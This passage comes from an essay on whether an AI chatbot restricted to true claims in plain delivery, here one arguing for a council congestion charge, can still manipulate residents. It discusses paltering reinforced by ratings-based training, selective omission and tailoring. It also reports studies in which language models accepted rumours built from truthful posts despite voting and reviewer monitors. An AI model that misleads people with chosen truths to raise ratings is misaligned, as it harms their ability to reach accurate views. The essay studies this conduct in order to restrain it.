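The council's chatbot could palter, or mislead with true statements, without changing its tone. Suppose a resident asks whether the charge will hurt local shops, and the library contains no study of shops. The chatbot could reply with an entry saying that more people walked through the centre of another city after it introduced a charge. She would probably conclude that the charge won't hurt shops. If that answer raises ratings, training will reinforce it, even if nobody at the council meant to mislead her. Ordinary training may already push models in this direction. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that paltering became more frequent and more harmful when language models were trained on human feedback.

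### Language models as the audience

Some residents will ask an AI assistant to read the arguments for them and report back. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested how well such assistants resist a misleading set of true statements. They showed 14 language models collections of truthful social media posts about six news events. Each collection hinted at a rumour that no single post established.

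Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one case, some posts described hostages in a Sydney café and another mentioned a count of 13 people. A model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post had said that the people counted were all hostages. (Accepting a rumour isn't quite the same as believing something false, since a rumour can turn out to be true. The mistake was to treat it as settled.)

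Checking by other models failed to stop most of the rumours. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model reviewed the posts along with the five copies' reports, it accepted between 58% and 70%. The copies had all read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

Hu and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks whether any single post would establish the claim if the post were accurate. Giving the models the monitor's verdict made their decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate. But the test is too strict as a general rule for arguments. The monitor found such a post in 6% of the rumour collections and in only 39% of the comparison collections, which were about claims that were not rumours. Many good arguments require the reader to combine two facts. For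 example, the comparison between buses and cars on the bridge would fail the test if the passenger numbers were in different entries.

They also tried to find misleading collections by measuring how strongly each post moved a model's belief, but they found similar patterns when the posts did support the conclusion. So the council can't tell from ratings alone which arguments mislead, because an argument can be effective either because it is decisive or because it invites a bad inference.

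The percentages come from models rather than people, so they are not direct evidence about residents. They are more relevant to a developer who plans to have a language model vet every combination of four arguments.

### What the persuaders could still vary

None of these experiments held delivery fixed. In the third conspiracy study, GPT-4o had to be truthful but could choose its tone, order and emphasis and adapt them to each person. The content-only restriction does nearly the opposite, since it fixes delivery but doesn't by itself require claims to be true. Also, nobody had trained GPT-4o on people's ratings to find the most persuasive true claims, so a chatbot with that training might have an effect of more than 8 points using only true claims.

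*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used a method that could fill this gap. In two experiments with 2,193 people who believed a conspiracy theory, the researchers removed one feature at a time from a chatbot that argued against the theory. Telling the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments substantially reduced its effect. No other change did, including halving the length of its replies, presenting the conversation as a debate, or replacing it with a single message. But no version fixed the chatbot's tone or wording while leaving its facts alone. Most versions were also tested on only about 130 people, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not a drop of a fifth.

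After the policy game in which o3 tried to persuade people by revealing facts, Moore and colleagues worked out what their fact-only program would have chosen given the same facts. When o3 couldn't see people's preferences, it won 51% of games, but the program would have made the choice o3 wanted in only 2%. When o3 could see the preferences, it won 66%, and the program would have made that choice in 17%.

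Rhetoric may not account for the whole gap, because the program also kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas people might go along with the persuader because they would lose nothing by it. And people almost never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made. A better comparison would be with a second group of people who see the same facts in plain prose.

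### The missing experiment

To test the restriction itself, researchers would start with a library of true claims on both sides of several questions. They would then separately vary whether the AI optimizes which claims it uses and whether it optimizes how it delivers them.

| | Fixed, plain delivery | Optimized delivery |
|---|---|---|
| **Random claims from one side** | Baseline | Effect of delivery alone |
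| **Optimized claims from one side** | The content-only restriction | A truthful but otherwise unrestricted persuader |

A fifth group would read the whole library, covering both sides, in the same plain prose. Only this group's average answer would show what people conclude from the full evidence.

Some of the questions should have answers that the researchers know and the participants don't, such as whether traffic fell in a particular city after it introduced a charge. The researchers would toss a coin to decide which side the AI argues. They could then test whether the AI can use true claims to move people toward a wrong answer. Conspiracy theories are less suitable for this test because nearly all of them are false and people have often heard of them.

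The researchers would train the AI on one group of people and test it on another, with the same amount of training for each optimized version. In the plain versions, everyone would get the same number of claims and words, the claims would appear in random order, and the writer would never see the ratings. To check for tailoring, the researchers could add a version in which the AI picks claims for each person. They could also ask people which reason changed their mind, and measure everyone's beliefs again a month later.

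To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups, such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of its five groups, or nearly 8,000 in total. That is about a tenth of the number who took part in the *Levers* experiments. The calculation assumes that individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, an estimate based on the confidence intervals in the first conspiracy study.

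The most informative comparison would be on the questions where the AI argued for the wrong answer. If optimized claims in plain prose misled people almost as often as the version with optimized delivery, fixing delivery would do little to protect people. If the optimized claims misled people no more often than random claims from the same side, the main danger would be hearing only one side, and optimizing the choice of arguments would add little to it.

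## Whether a persuader that gives only reasons can still manipulate

Even if someone ran that experiment and found that the restricted chatbot rarely led people to a wrong answer, philosophers would still disagree about whether it manipulates people. Some would say it doesn't because it gives only reasons, while others would object to how it chooses those reasons.

### The case that reasons are enough

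The usual defence of rational persuasion is that it respects people's capacity for reason. Mitchell and Douglas think this is too generous, but they explain that, on this defence, rational persuasion respects autonomy because people who get only reasons can still make up their own minds.

The plain version of the Mill Street argument fits this description well, because a resident can argue with its claims much more easily than with the word "poison". They can ask where the figure of 31 children came from, notice that the council doesn't know how many of the cases traffic caused, and decide that £25 a week is too much to pay for a 12% cut in nitrogen dioxide.

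Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further and treats persuading people with reasons as an essential way of recognizing their rational agency. Galley is writing about moral questions, but the point seems to apply here too. A council that imposed the charge without arguing for it would arguably show residents less respect than one whose chatbot tried to convince them.

Another version of the defence rests on consent. According to *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023), Ana Nettel and Georges Roque accept that argument and manipulation can both persuade, but think argument is ethically unproblematic because it persuades with the listener's acceptance and consent.

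Their description of manipulation is less favourable to the chatbot. In Breakey's summary, manipulation involves dissimulation, especially about the persuader's real aims and methods, and constraint, which can mean not fully presenting the relevant reasons and alternatives. The council can state its aim openly. But a library with forty arguments for the charge and none against it constrains residents in this sense, however plainly the staff write it, because a resident who is free to reject all four arguments on her screen still can't weigh the ones the staff left out.

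Arguments can also put pressure on people. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) doubts that anyone can fully separate the force of an argument from the force of the person giving it, especially in conversation. Fixed delivery helps the council here, because a flat-voiced chatbot has much less personal presence than an insistent neighbour on the doorstep, and nobody has to worry about offending it.

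Restricting a persuader to reasons doesn't settle whether it should be speaking at all. Mitchell and Douglas imagine Bertha, who has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, gives Bertha reasons for one option before Bertha has had time to think. Alice oversteps even if her reasons are excellent. A council has every right to argue for its own traffic policy, but a chatbot that raised abortion with someone because her browsing suggested a pregnancy would overstep as Alice does, even if it wrote in plain prose.

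### Sound arguments from a politician who doesn't care

The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who finds out what most voters want, then tailors her arguments and promises to that. She doesn't care about the issues, only about winning. Once in office she keeps every promise, because she wants a second term.

This politician already relies on arguments, so she could accept a content-only restriction without changing much. If she manipulates her voters, the restriction is not enough to prevent manipulation.

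Mitchell and Douglas say that one thing she does wrong is mislead voters about her own values, beliefs and intentions. The restricted chatbot can be less misleading. The unrestricted one agreed with residents' complaints about parking, which implied a sympathy that was only a tactic. The restricted one expresses no sympathy, and if the website explains that the council built it to win support for the charge, residents know its purpose.

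It is less clear that a voter can complain about the cynic's motive alone. A sincere politician could have given the same speech word for word and kept the same promises. The difference is that the cynic would have used a bad argument if the polls had shown that voters preferred it. The council's library limits this, since the chatbot can't use an argument that the staff have rejected. But among the forty arguments in it, the chatbot will still pick a weak one over a strong one whenever the weak one raises ratings more.

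### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Klenk uses Gorin's politician to show that even very good reasons can be used to manipulate, if the persuader cares only whether they work. Klenk understands goals in terms of function, so the indifference view also covers machines that have no intentions. For example, the function of YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is to keep people watching, and it doesn't choose a video in order to reveal a reason for watching it.

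By this standard, the content-only restriction changes little. A resident sees the asthma argument instead of the one about bus revenue because it raises ratings more. The council can partly defend this by saying that its staff put each argument in the library because it was a true and relevant reason. But the chatbot's only choice is which four arguments to show her, and the staff's reasons for building the library don't explain that choice.

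Klenk suggests applying the view by comparing the method a persuader chose with the one it would have chosen to reveal reasons. The council could ask a panel of supporters and opponents of the charge to pick the four most important arguments in the library. A chatbot that picked four at random would share an average of 0.4 arguments with the panel. If the trained chatbot shared three, which would happen by chance about once in 630 times, persuading residents and informing them would seem to take much the same arguments.

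Klenk imagines a trickster like Donald Trump discovering that voters are rational and fully informed. The trickster would switch to good arguments because nothing else worked, and Klenk thinks he would still be acting manipulatively. His speeches could be identical to an honest politician's, so on Klenk's view the speeches alone can't show whether a speaker is manipulating.

Distinguishing an honest adviser from a chatbot that picks arguments for their ratings would require changing the audience. The council could train one copy of the chatbot on residents who read carefully and another on residents who skim. An honest adviser might choose simpler arguments for people who skim, but not arguments that fail on a second reading. If the second copy chose such arguments, it would be clear that ratings explained the choices of both copies, even if the first copy's arguments seemed more respectable.

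So Klenk's objection is to the council chatbot's goal, and restricting the chatbot to choosing arguments doesn't answer it. A chatbot that could use any tone might pass Klenk's test if its reward depended on how well residents could explain both sides afterwards, because it would then tell a joke or draw a picture to help them understand.

The view may be too broad, and Klenk acknowledges the risk of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. The view also implies that filling the library with excellent arguments could make the council's chatbot nearly harmless without making it any less manipulative.

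### Manipulation as causing a mistake

Robert Noggle's account depends more on what happens in the listener's mind. According to Mitchell and Douglas, Noggle holds that manipulation always induces a mistake, in which the target either adopts an inappropriate attitude or gives a reason more or less weight than it deserves. The mistake is also what makes manipulation wrong on his account.

Fixing delivery prevents some of these mistakes, such as overrating a danger because of a frightening metaphor, but residents can still give evidence too much weight. They might hear about the most successful of twenty cities and assume it is typical, or count four arguments based on the same traffic forecast as four separate findings. On Noggle's account, a chatbot that wins them over this way manipulates them, but it doesn't manipulate a neighbour who reads the same arguments and allows for how the chatbot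 chose them.

Noggle and Klenk therefore disagree about careful listeners. The wary listener who saw three positive drug trials out of ten reasoned without error and knew she had learned very little. By Noggle's standard, the company at most tried to manipulate her, whereas by Klenk's, its choice of trials was manipulative however she interpreted them.

Mitchell and Douglas include mistakes that a persuader causes carelessly as well as intentionally, so it would not be enough for the council to say that nobody meant residents to make mistakes. Once the staff know how easily people overlook missing evidence, they are at least careless if they keep rewarding the chatbot for whatever persuades residents.

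A listener can also end up with a false belief without misjudging any of the evidence. In another of Mitchell and Douglas's examples, Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is unexpectedly closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it is usually open at this time, that the sign in the window gives these hours, that it is a weekday, and that several regular customers he has talked to today didn't mention a closure. These are all true and would normally be good evidence, so Mitchell and Douglas count this as rational persuasion, even though Charles will waste a trip if he acts on it.

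Daphne's act is wrong because of what she knows. The chatbot may have no information about shops beyond its library, but the council may have more. Suppose an unpublished council study predicts that shops will lose trade, while the library contains only encouraging figures about pedestrians in another city. If the staff chose those figures to reassure residents about the shops, the council is treating residents as Daphne treated Charles, even though the entries are accurate and the tone is flat.

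Mitchell and Douglas make a similar point about someone who collects real evidence against human-caused climate change and publishes it without the far stronger evidence on the other side. Even weak evidence can have a large effect. They cite an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues in which people saw a petition rejecting human-caused climate change, signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The petition lowered people's estimates of how many scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. When people also read that 97% of climate experts accept this, the two messages cancelled out. The number 31,000 sounds large because the message omits the total number of scientists, and a library of plain facts could easily contain numbers like that.

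### Telling each audience something different

Another complaint about tailoring is that the persuader may not treat people as equals. Mitchell and Douglas discuss an example by Claudia Mills in which a politician visits a blue-collar neighbourhood and talks about jobs, but doesn't mention that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but not about his plan to cut spending on AIDS research, which he mentions only to a group that campaigns against the deficit.

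Mills defends the politician by arguing that nobody can cover every policy at every event, so it is reasonable to focus on what the audience considers most important. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he avoids gay rights because the subject would lose him votes, even though the conservative voters may care about it as much as they do about jobs. These voters may wrongly conclude that he has nothing important to say about it, and he is arguably using them as tools for getting elected.

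A chatbot that picks four arguments for each resident could leave things out for either reason. If it doesn't tell the churchwarden that the charge helps poor households, he probably loses little. Telling only cyclists that many drivers will stay at home is worse, because a bus rider who knew this might doubt the £20 million for new routes. Giving everyone the same four arguments would prevent this, but the chatbot would still leave out whatever put off the average resident.

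McKenna is more sympathetic to tailoring, at least as it affects the listener's own reasoning. Suppose a conservative takes climate change more seriously after hearing it described as an opportunity for business innovation. McKenna considers this change rational, because the framing removed something that had kept him from appreciating the evidence. But McKenna also argues that a method can bring about a rational change of mind and still be unethical. Even if the churchwarden is right to find the argument about the cathedral's stonework convincing, the council might still owe him an explanation of why he got that argument.

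Targeting may have only modest effects in elections. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study of Facebook adverts during the 2018 midterms in Texas, which found almost no effect on overall turnout, though adverts about abortion raised turnout among women in competitive districts by 1.86 percentage points.

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, accepts that rational persuasion can do harm but attributes much of that harm to the online setting. Marin's example is someone looking online for a healthier diet. Supporters of high-fat and high-carbohydrate diets disagree about which blood marker matters most, and both can cite scientific studies. A reader without medical training can't tell which case is stronger, so the outcome may depend on which side she reads first. Marin thinks she should stay undecided and follow her doctor's advice, and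 that online platforms do harm by encouraging people to trust their own reasoning too much.

This is a serious problem for the claim that people can inspect and reject what they read. Few residents could say whether the forecast of a 12% fall in nitrogen dioxide comes from a good model, and a tidy page of figures may make them feel better qualified to judge than they are. Marin's remedy works better for diets than for politics. Residents have no equivalent of a family doctor to consult about congestion charges, and in a referendum they have to vote or abstain whether or not they understand the model.

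### Leaving out a fact because it might mislead

The council's staff may sincerely believe in the charge and leave out only facts that they think would confuse people. Breakey examines this kind of case through Anna and Bob, who are discussing abortion. Anna is pro-choice, and she knows some true facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

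1. The persuader aims to persuade the listener of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and rationally justifiable.
3. The persuader knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The persuader deliberately doesn't mention it, out of concern that it could mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

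Suppose the staff know of a survey in which a third of shopkeepers in another city said they lost customers during the first year of a charge. The staff consider the survey misleading because trade later recovered, so they leave it out of the library. The first four conditions then hold before the chatbot chooses any arguments.

The fifth depends on what residents expect, and a fixed, neutral delivery could make things worse. Breakey thinks rational manipulation requires the persuader to hide, to some extent, the determination to win. A chatbot that pesters people and exclaims about poisoned children puts them on their guard in a way that one that sounds like an official report does not. McKenna makes a similar point about a historian who states facts in an "objective style" but picks only those that flatter a favourite figure. McKenna thinks this is clearly manipulative, even though it may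 count as rational persuasion.

Breakey accepts some selection of arguments. A persuader may concentrate on the points that seem most telling and leave out others for lack of time. Leaving out something the listener already knows isn't manipulative either, so someone arguing for the charge can omit the most obvious objection, that drivers would have to pay it.

These exemptions do little to excuse the council. Its chatbot concentrates on the arguments that raise ratings, which may not be the most telling ones. Breakey also says that lack of time is no excuse in long or repeated exchanges, because the persuader eventually has a chance to mention the awkward fact. Residents could come back to the chatbot for four more arguments at any time. Mentioning the survey in small print wouldn't excuse the council either if the purpose was to keep people from noticing it.

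According to Breakey, rational manipulation wrongs people because they haven't consented to it. It also fails to respect their ability to reason, and their right to run their own lives and decide what to learn. Breakey holds that it can't be effective if the listener understands it and agrees to it, which suggests a test. The council could put a notice above the chat explaining that the chatbot gives only arguments for the charge and chooses the ones that persuade most people. Any gain in ratings that disappeared once the notice was up would have depended on residents not knowing this.

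Much of the gain might remain after residents see the notice, as most of ChatGPT's persuasiveness did when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about its political bias. But that wouldn't prove that residents had taken the notice into account, since many of Enke's participants ignored how their information had been selected even though they knew the selection rule.

Breakey also considers the objection that it is inconsistent to condemn subtler influences on an argument when we tolerate jingles, perfume and attractive models in advertising. Breakey replies, in part, that a person can step back from a jingle and think more objectively, but can't do this with selected evidence because the persuader has already interfered with what she would be thinking about. If this is right, the content-only restriction removes the influences that residents can best resist by thinking carefully and leaves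 one that careful thought may not correct.

Breakey is especially worried about governments. A system for suppressing false claims could slip into suppressing true claims that might mislead people, and then true claims that are politically unwelcome. The staff who left out the shopkeepers' survey might find it hard to say whether they did so because it might mislead people or because it was politically unwelcome.

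### Lawyers and other advocates

An obvious reply is that a defence barrister presents whatever evidence helps her client and doesn't wrong the jury by leaving the rest to the prosecution. Breakey accepts this because jurors know that lawyers may be holding things back. People also expect salespeople and politicians to give only their own side, but not to lie. Lawyers' duties are also public knowledge, and the law often sets them out.

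On this account, a chatbot clearly labelled as the council's advocate might not be rationally manipulating anyone, even with the same library and training. But the label has to change what people expect. Breakey gives examples of people whose roles are ambiguous, such as a doctor who recommends a treatment and must also obtain informed consent, or a best friend who sells cars. A council's role is similarly ambiguous, because it uses the same website to argue for the charge and to tell residents when to put their bins out. Residents could reasonably expect it to be equally frank about both.

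The comparison with lawyers also leaves out much of what makes a trial fair. An opponent can supply what the barrister omitted, as in the Athenian court, and a judge can stop either of them. Suppose the barrister instead visited each juror at home with four true facts chosen for that juror. We would not excuse her on the grounds that advocates always select their evidence. A chatbot that tailors its arguments in private conversations is closer to this barrister than to the one in court.

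Barristers are an awkward case for Klenk's view, since they choose arguments in order to win. One solution is to apply the view to the trial as a whole. If a trial's function is to reveal reasons by having each side argue as well as it can, then that function helps explain why the barrister argues as she does. The council's chatbot might avoid counting as manipulative in the same way if it shared its page with an equally capable chatbot working for the shopkeepers.

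### Who supplies the arguments

A persuader could treat every listener fairly and still have too much influence over a public debate. McKenna's main concern in *Sophistry on Steroids?* is that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the set of arguments people use to discuss important moral and political issues. McKenna starts from research suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans. AI has since beaten champion debaters in typed conversations, which makes the concern more pressing.

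The content-only restriction doesn't address one side reaching far more people than the other. Suppose 50,000 residents talk to the council's chatbot and 2,000 read a leaflet from the shopkeepers. Even if the chatbot is clearly labelled and nobody makes a mistake in reasoning, most of the arguments people repeat to each other will be the council's.

This concern also complicates the case against tailoring. If the chatbot gives everyone the same four arguments, it treats residents equally, but they may discuss only those four. If it picks four for each person, perhaps twenty of the forty will circulate, and a bus rider and a cyclist who compare the arguments they were given might notice the tension between them.

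*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* begins by predicting that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and may well not be reliably truthful. A library of checked arguments would solve part of the truthfulness problem. But if AI becomes that persuasive, finding an argument convincing could be much weaker evidence that it is sound.

Suppose a human debater can convince a resident of 60% of the true conclusions he argues for and 20% of the false ones. When he convinces her of a conclusion, the odds that it is true triple. If an AI could convince her of 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones, the odds would rise by only about 6%. Even if she checked every reason the AI gave her and found nothing wrong, being convinced would give her almost no evidence that its conclusion was true.

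## Rules on which arguments must be given and how

A rule on arguments helps if it raises an AI's success with true conclusions relative to its success with false ones. Suppose a very persuasive AI can convince people of 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones, and a rule cuts these shares to 80% and 40%. Being convinced would then double the odds that a conclusion is true, instead of raising them by 6%. A rule that halved both shares would make the AI much less persuasive, but being convinced would still raise the odds by only 6%.

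### Evidence against the charge

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who appears before a judge without the other side present must disclose every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt her client. The council's chatbot always argues without the other side present, so it could have a similar duty to show the strongest evidence against the charge along with its four arguments in favour.

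The council shouldn't choose which objections its website shows, because staff who watch the ratings would be tempted to pick one that does little damage, such as that the payment website is confusing. Instead, the shopkeepers and other opponents could nominate five objections, and the website could show two of them, chosen at random, in the same plain prose.

When an argument is one example out of many, adding a single piece of contrary evidence does little to correct the impression the example gives. If the drug company with three positive trials out of ten had to add one negative trial, a naive listener would still put the chance that the drug works at 0.69, compared with 0.16 if the company had to report the full count. So an entry about a city where traffic fell by 15% should also give the average change in traffic across all cities that have tried a charge. Collecting those figures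 is probably the main expense of this rule.

The duty covers only what the persuader knows. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. A council that must publish bad news about shops also has a reason not to commission the study. One remedy is to require it to list the obvious questions it has not investigated.

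### Whether mentioning the other side costs persuasion

If a campaign's chatbot must mention opposing arguments, decades of research suggest that how persuasive it remains depends on whether it can answer them. Researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions opposing arguments, and refutational if it also rebuts them.

*Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* found that two-sided messages are more persuasive than one-sided messages if they rebut the opposing arguments (refutational messages), and less persuasive if they don't. *Testing a model of message sidedness* found the same pattern in an experiment with 17 different messages, so a few unusual texts probably didn't produce it. According to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 studies and 20,111 people. O'Keefe found the same pattern for subjects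 other than advertising, where refutational messages were also more credible than one-sided ones. In consumer advertising, refutational and one-sided messages did not differ significantly in credibility or persuasiveness, though there were few relevant studies.

This is encouraging for the duty, because it should reduce a persuader's influence least when the objections have good answers. Objections to true conclusions are more likely to have good answers than objections to false ones, so the duty should widen the gap in persuasiveness between true and false conclusions.

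But the same findings also show how to evade the rule. If a chatbot can choose which objection to raise, it will choose one it can easily rebut, and residents will trust it more for having raised one. This is another reason to let opponents nominate the objections. Opponents should also see the council's rebuttals and have room for a short reply. Even with these safeguards, a good rebuttal of a good objection might still mislead residents. The research can't show how much, because it measured how far people agreed with a message, not whether they reached the right answer.

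### How drug advertisements must present risks

US rules on prescription drug advertising require advertisers to disclose a drug's risks and also govern how they present them. Federal regulations require "fair balance" between the information about a drug's effectiveness and the information about its side effects. Television and radio advertisements must also include a "major statement" of the most important risks.

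A company could technically meet these duties by having an actor read the side effects too fast to follow, over pictures of a happy couple on a beach. In 2007 Congress required the major statement to be "clear, conspicuous, and neutral". Ropes & Gray's *16 Years in the Making* (2023) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule to implement this requirement in 2010 and published the final rule in November 2023.

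The final rule has five standards:

1. The statement uses language that consumers readily understand.
2. Its volume, articulation and pacing make it at least as easy to understand as the rest of the soundtrack.
3. On television, the risks appear in speech and text at the same time.
4. The text is easy to read.
5. No sound or image during the statement is likely to interfere with understanding it.

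The second standard is a useful model for the council because it is relative. The company only has to treat the risks at least as well as the benefits, so nobody has to decide what a neutral pace would be. The council could similarly require objections to be as prominent and readable as the arguments they answer, and an outsider could check this in an afternoon.

However, JD Supra's *I Can See Clearly Now* notes that the neutrality requirement applies only to the major statement, so the rest of the advertisement can still show images such as a beach. Citeline's *Rx Drug TV Ads Must Present ‘Major Statement’ Simultaneously* reports that companies may even play upbeat music during the statement. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Final Rule and FAQ Regarding Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertising*, the rule doesn't affect what the statement contains.

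Companies can also weaken a warning about serious side effects by adding trivial ones, because the longer list can seem less alarming than the serious ones alone. Psychologists call this dilution. The council could do the same by listing the shopkeepers' losses among five complaints about parking signs. A rule that requires contrary evidence therefore needs to set a maximum amount as well as a minimum.

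### Facts with too much influence

Courts sometimes keep out evidence that is true and relevant. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude evidence if its "probative value is substantially outweighed" by dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or needless repetition. The official notes describe unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one.

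In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged a man with possessing a gun after a felony conviction. He offered to admit that he had a qualifying conviction so the jury wouldn't learn it was for a serious assault. The prosecutors refused because they wanted the jury to see the record. The Supreme Court sided with the defendant because his admission would prove the prior conviction that the charge required, while the details could lead jurors to convict him for being violent.

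The council could apply a similar test to each entry in its library. First, it would measure how far the entry moves an ordinary resident's opinion. Then it would ask two panels to study the library and the objections, with the entry missing from one panel's copy. The difference between the panels' opinions is a rough measure of how much the entry ought to matter. Suppose the story about the six-year-old moves ordinary residents by 6 points and the panels differ by 1, while the figure of 31 children moves residents by 3 and the panels differ by 3. The figure supports the same conclusion with less distortion, so the council should use it and drop the story.

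This test would also catch repetition. If three entries rest on the same traffic forecast, removing one of them should hardly affect a panel that still has the other two. (The council would have to avoid removing all three for that reason.)

Whoever recruits the panels has a lot of power, and an official who dislikes a fact could call it prejudicial. Rule 403 guards against this by requiring that the danger of prejudice "substantially" outweigh the evidence's value before a judge can exclude it, so evidence stays in when the balance is close. The test would also be expensive, because detecting a 1-point difference between panels takes thousands of people. Few of them would read forty arguments carefully.

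### Fewer claims, and the same ones for everyone

A cap on volume is much easier to enforce. The council could allow twelve checkable claims per conversation and make the chatbot pause between replies. In the experiment with debaters, holding an AI to roughly human length and speed removed about 30% of its persuasive effect, so this cap would probably make the council's chatbot noticeably less persuasive too.

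A determined developer could get around a cap on claims by packing three into one sentence, putting the rest in a chart, or inviting the resident back tomorrow. A cap also worsens selective reporting, which is a more basic problem, because a company allowed to show only three of its ten trials has an excuse for hiding the other seven. It would be better to cap only the claims in favour of the charge, leave totals and contrary evidence uncapped, and let residents ask for more. Even then, a cap would restrain good cases along with bad ones. It would increase the advantage of true conclusions over false ones only if false ones depend more on the number of claims, which seems plausible but which the experiments didn't test.

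AI companies' rules contain a partial precedent for giving everyone the same arguments. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibited content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups" but allowed persuasion aimed at a broad audience (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The approved answer offers neutral information on subjects he cares about, then the general case for Candidate Y. The rule forbids tailoring arguments to him even at his own request, because a campaigner could otherwise pose as the voter they want to manipulate.

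The approved answer still involves some tailoring, since the model selects which neutral facts are relevant to a father of daughters. The rule is also easy to get round, because a campaign can ask for a hundred general speeches, each stressing something different, and send each one to the group it suits. The council can control every step between the library and the resident, not only the writing.

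If every resident sees the same arguments, some will read about topics that don't concern them, as when a cyclist reads about parking. The council could avoid much of this by letting residents choose a topic from a fixed menu. Everyone who picks "buses" would see the same arguments and objections, and the chatbot would know nothing else about them. The council could then publish every page in full, so a cyclist could see what the chatbot told bus riders.

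### Disclosing how the chatbot chose

The notice should tell residents how the chatbot selected its arguments: "This chatbot is rewarded when your support for the charge goes up. It chose these four arguments from forty, all in favour." A typical disclosure, which tells residents that they are talking to an AI, would be nearly useless here because labels naming an AI author made no significant difference to persuasion.

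People who know a selection rule often forget it. Enke's on-screen reminder about hidden evidence halved the error, which suggests putting the notice about the rule next to the final rating scale rather than at the top of the page. Disclosure alone probably does less than a duty to supply the missing evidence.

The council could publish how often the chatbot showed each argument, along with the staff's ranking of the arguments by importance. This may be more useful to people who study the chatbot than to those who talk to it. If the staff's top-ranked argument appeared in 2% of conversations, a journalist could ask why. The drawback is that the council's opponents would learn which of its messages work.

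Messages that state their conclusion explicitly are, on average, more persuasive than messages that don't. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) discusses studies that compare the two, using messages such as AIDS announcements that did or didn't recommend condoms. The council therefore has little to gain from pretending that its chatbot has no position.

### An opponent on the same page

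The shopkeepers could have their own chatbot on the same page as the council's, with the same model, plain style and number of claims. Each chatbot could answer the other, with a coin toss deciding which goes last. This should weaken the case for false conclusions most, because their opponents have more good arguments to use.

Competing speakers help much less when only one of them holds the evidence. In American criminal trials, prosecutors must give the defence any material evidence that favours the defendant. The council could likewise open its research files to the shopkeepers. It should also share the conversations used to train its chatbot, or the chatbot will be far better practised than its opponent.

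The council might evade the rule by choosing a weak opponent, or one that also wants some fact kept quiet. When the evidence is lopsided, giving both sides equal space makes the weak case look respectable, much as journalists can mislead the public by reporting both sides of a scientific question. Two chatbots trained on ratings may also compete to find the most upsetting facts. An opponent makes the arguments less one-sided but doesn't make either side choose its evidence for the right reason.

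### Rewarding accuracy instead of effect

The council could change the reward itself. An argument has diagnostic value if it is more likely to be available when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose the conclusion is that a charge will cut traffic by at least a tenth, and the chatbot can choose between two arguments:

- **Another city's success.** Supporters can find a city where traffic fell by 15% for 90% of the schemes that will work and 80% of those that won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, which should move a resident from 50% to 53%.
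- **A successful local trial.** Supporters can cite one for 60% of the schemes that will work and 10% of those that won't. The ratio is 6, which should move her from 50% to 86%.

If the first argument raises ratings by 7 points and the second by 4, a chatbot trained on ratings will choose the first, even though the second has more diagnostic value.

Selecting by diagnostic value means ranking all the evidence, for and against the conclusion, by how far it should shift someone's belief. If the local trial failed, that failure is diagnostic too, and a chatbot that may cite only successes would again be picking the best trials out of ten.

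Nobody knows the likelihood ratios for most real arguments, but a developer can train a chatbot without them by using questions that already have answers. Let t be 1 if the conclusion is true and 0 if it is false. If the conversation moves a listener's probability from p to q, the chatbot's reward is the reduction in her squared error:

Reward = (p − t)² − (q − t)²

Take a chatbot that moves people from 0.5 to 0.8.

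| Reward based on | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Accuracy | +0.21 | −0.39 |

If half its conclusions are true, the chatbot gains 0.30 per conversation under the first reward and loses an average of 0.09 under the second. To gain under the second reward, it has to move people to 0.8 mainly when the conclusion is true. If 80% of its conclusions were true, it would gain an average of 0.09. An argument that listeners habitually overrate will also lower the second reward.

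The council could take the training questions from past traffic schemes and hide the outcomes from the listeners. If it chose only schemes that succeeded, the chatbot would learn that arguing for charges is always rewarded, so opponents of charges should help choose the schemes. Lessons from other cities may also not apply to this city.

The method can't help decide whether it is fair to charge a hospital cleaner as much as a surgeon, because there is no outcome to check. A council that adopted it would also no longer have a persuader, since its chatbot would sometimes lower support for the charge. That is a good reason for residents to trust the chatbot, but also for a campaign manager to stop using it. I expect few campaigns would adopt such a reward unless the law required it.

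### What current AI rules require

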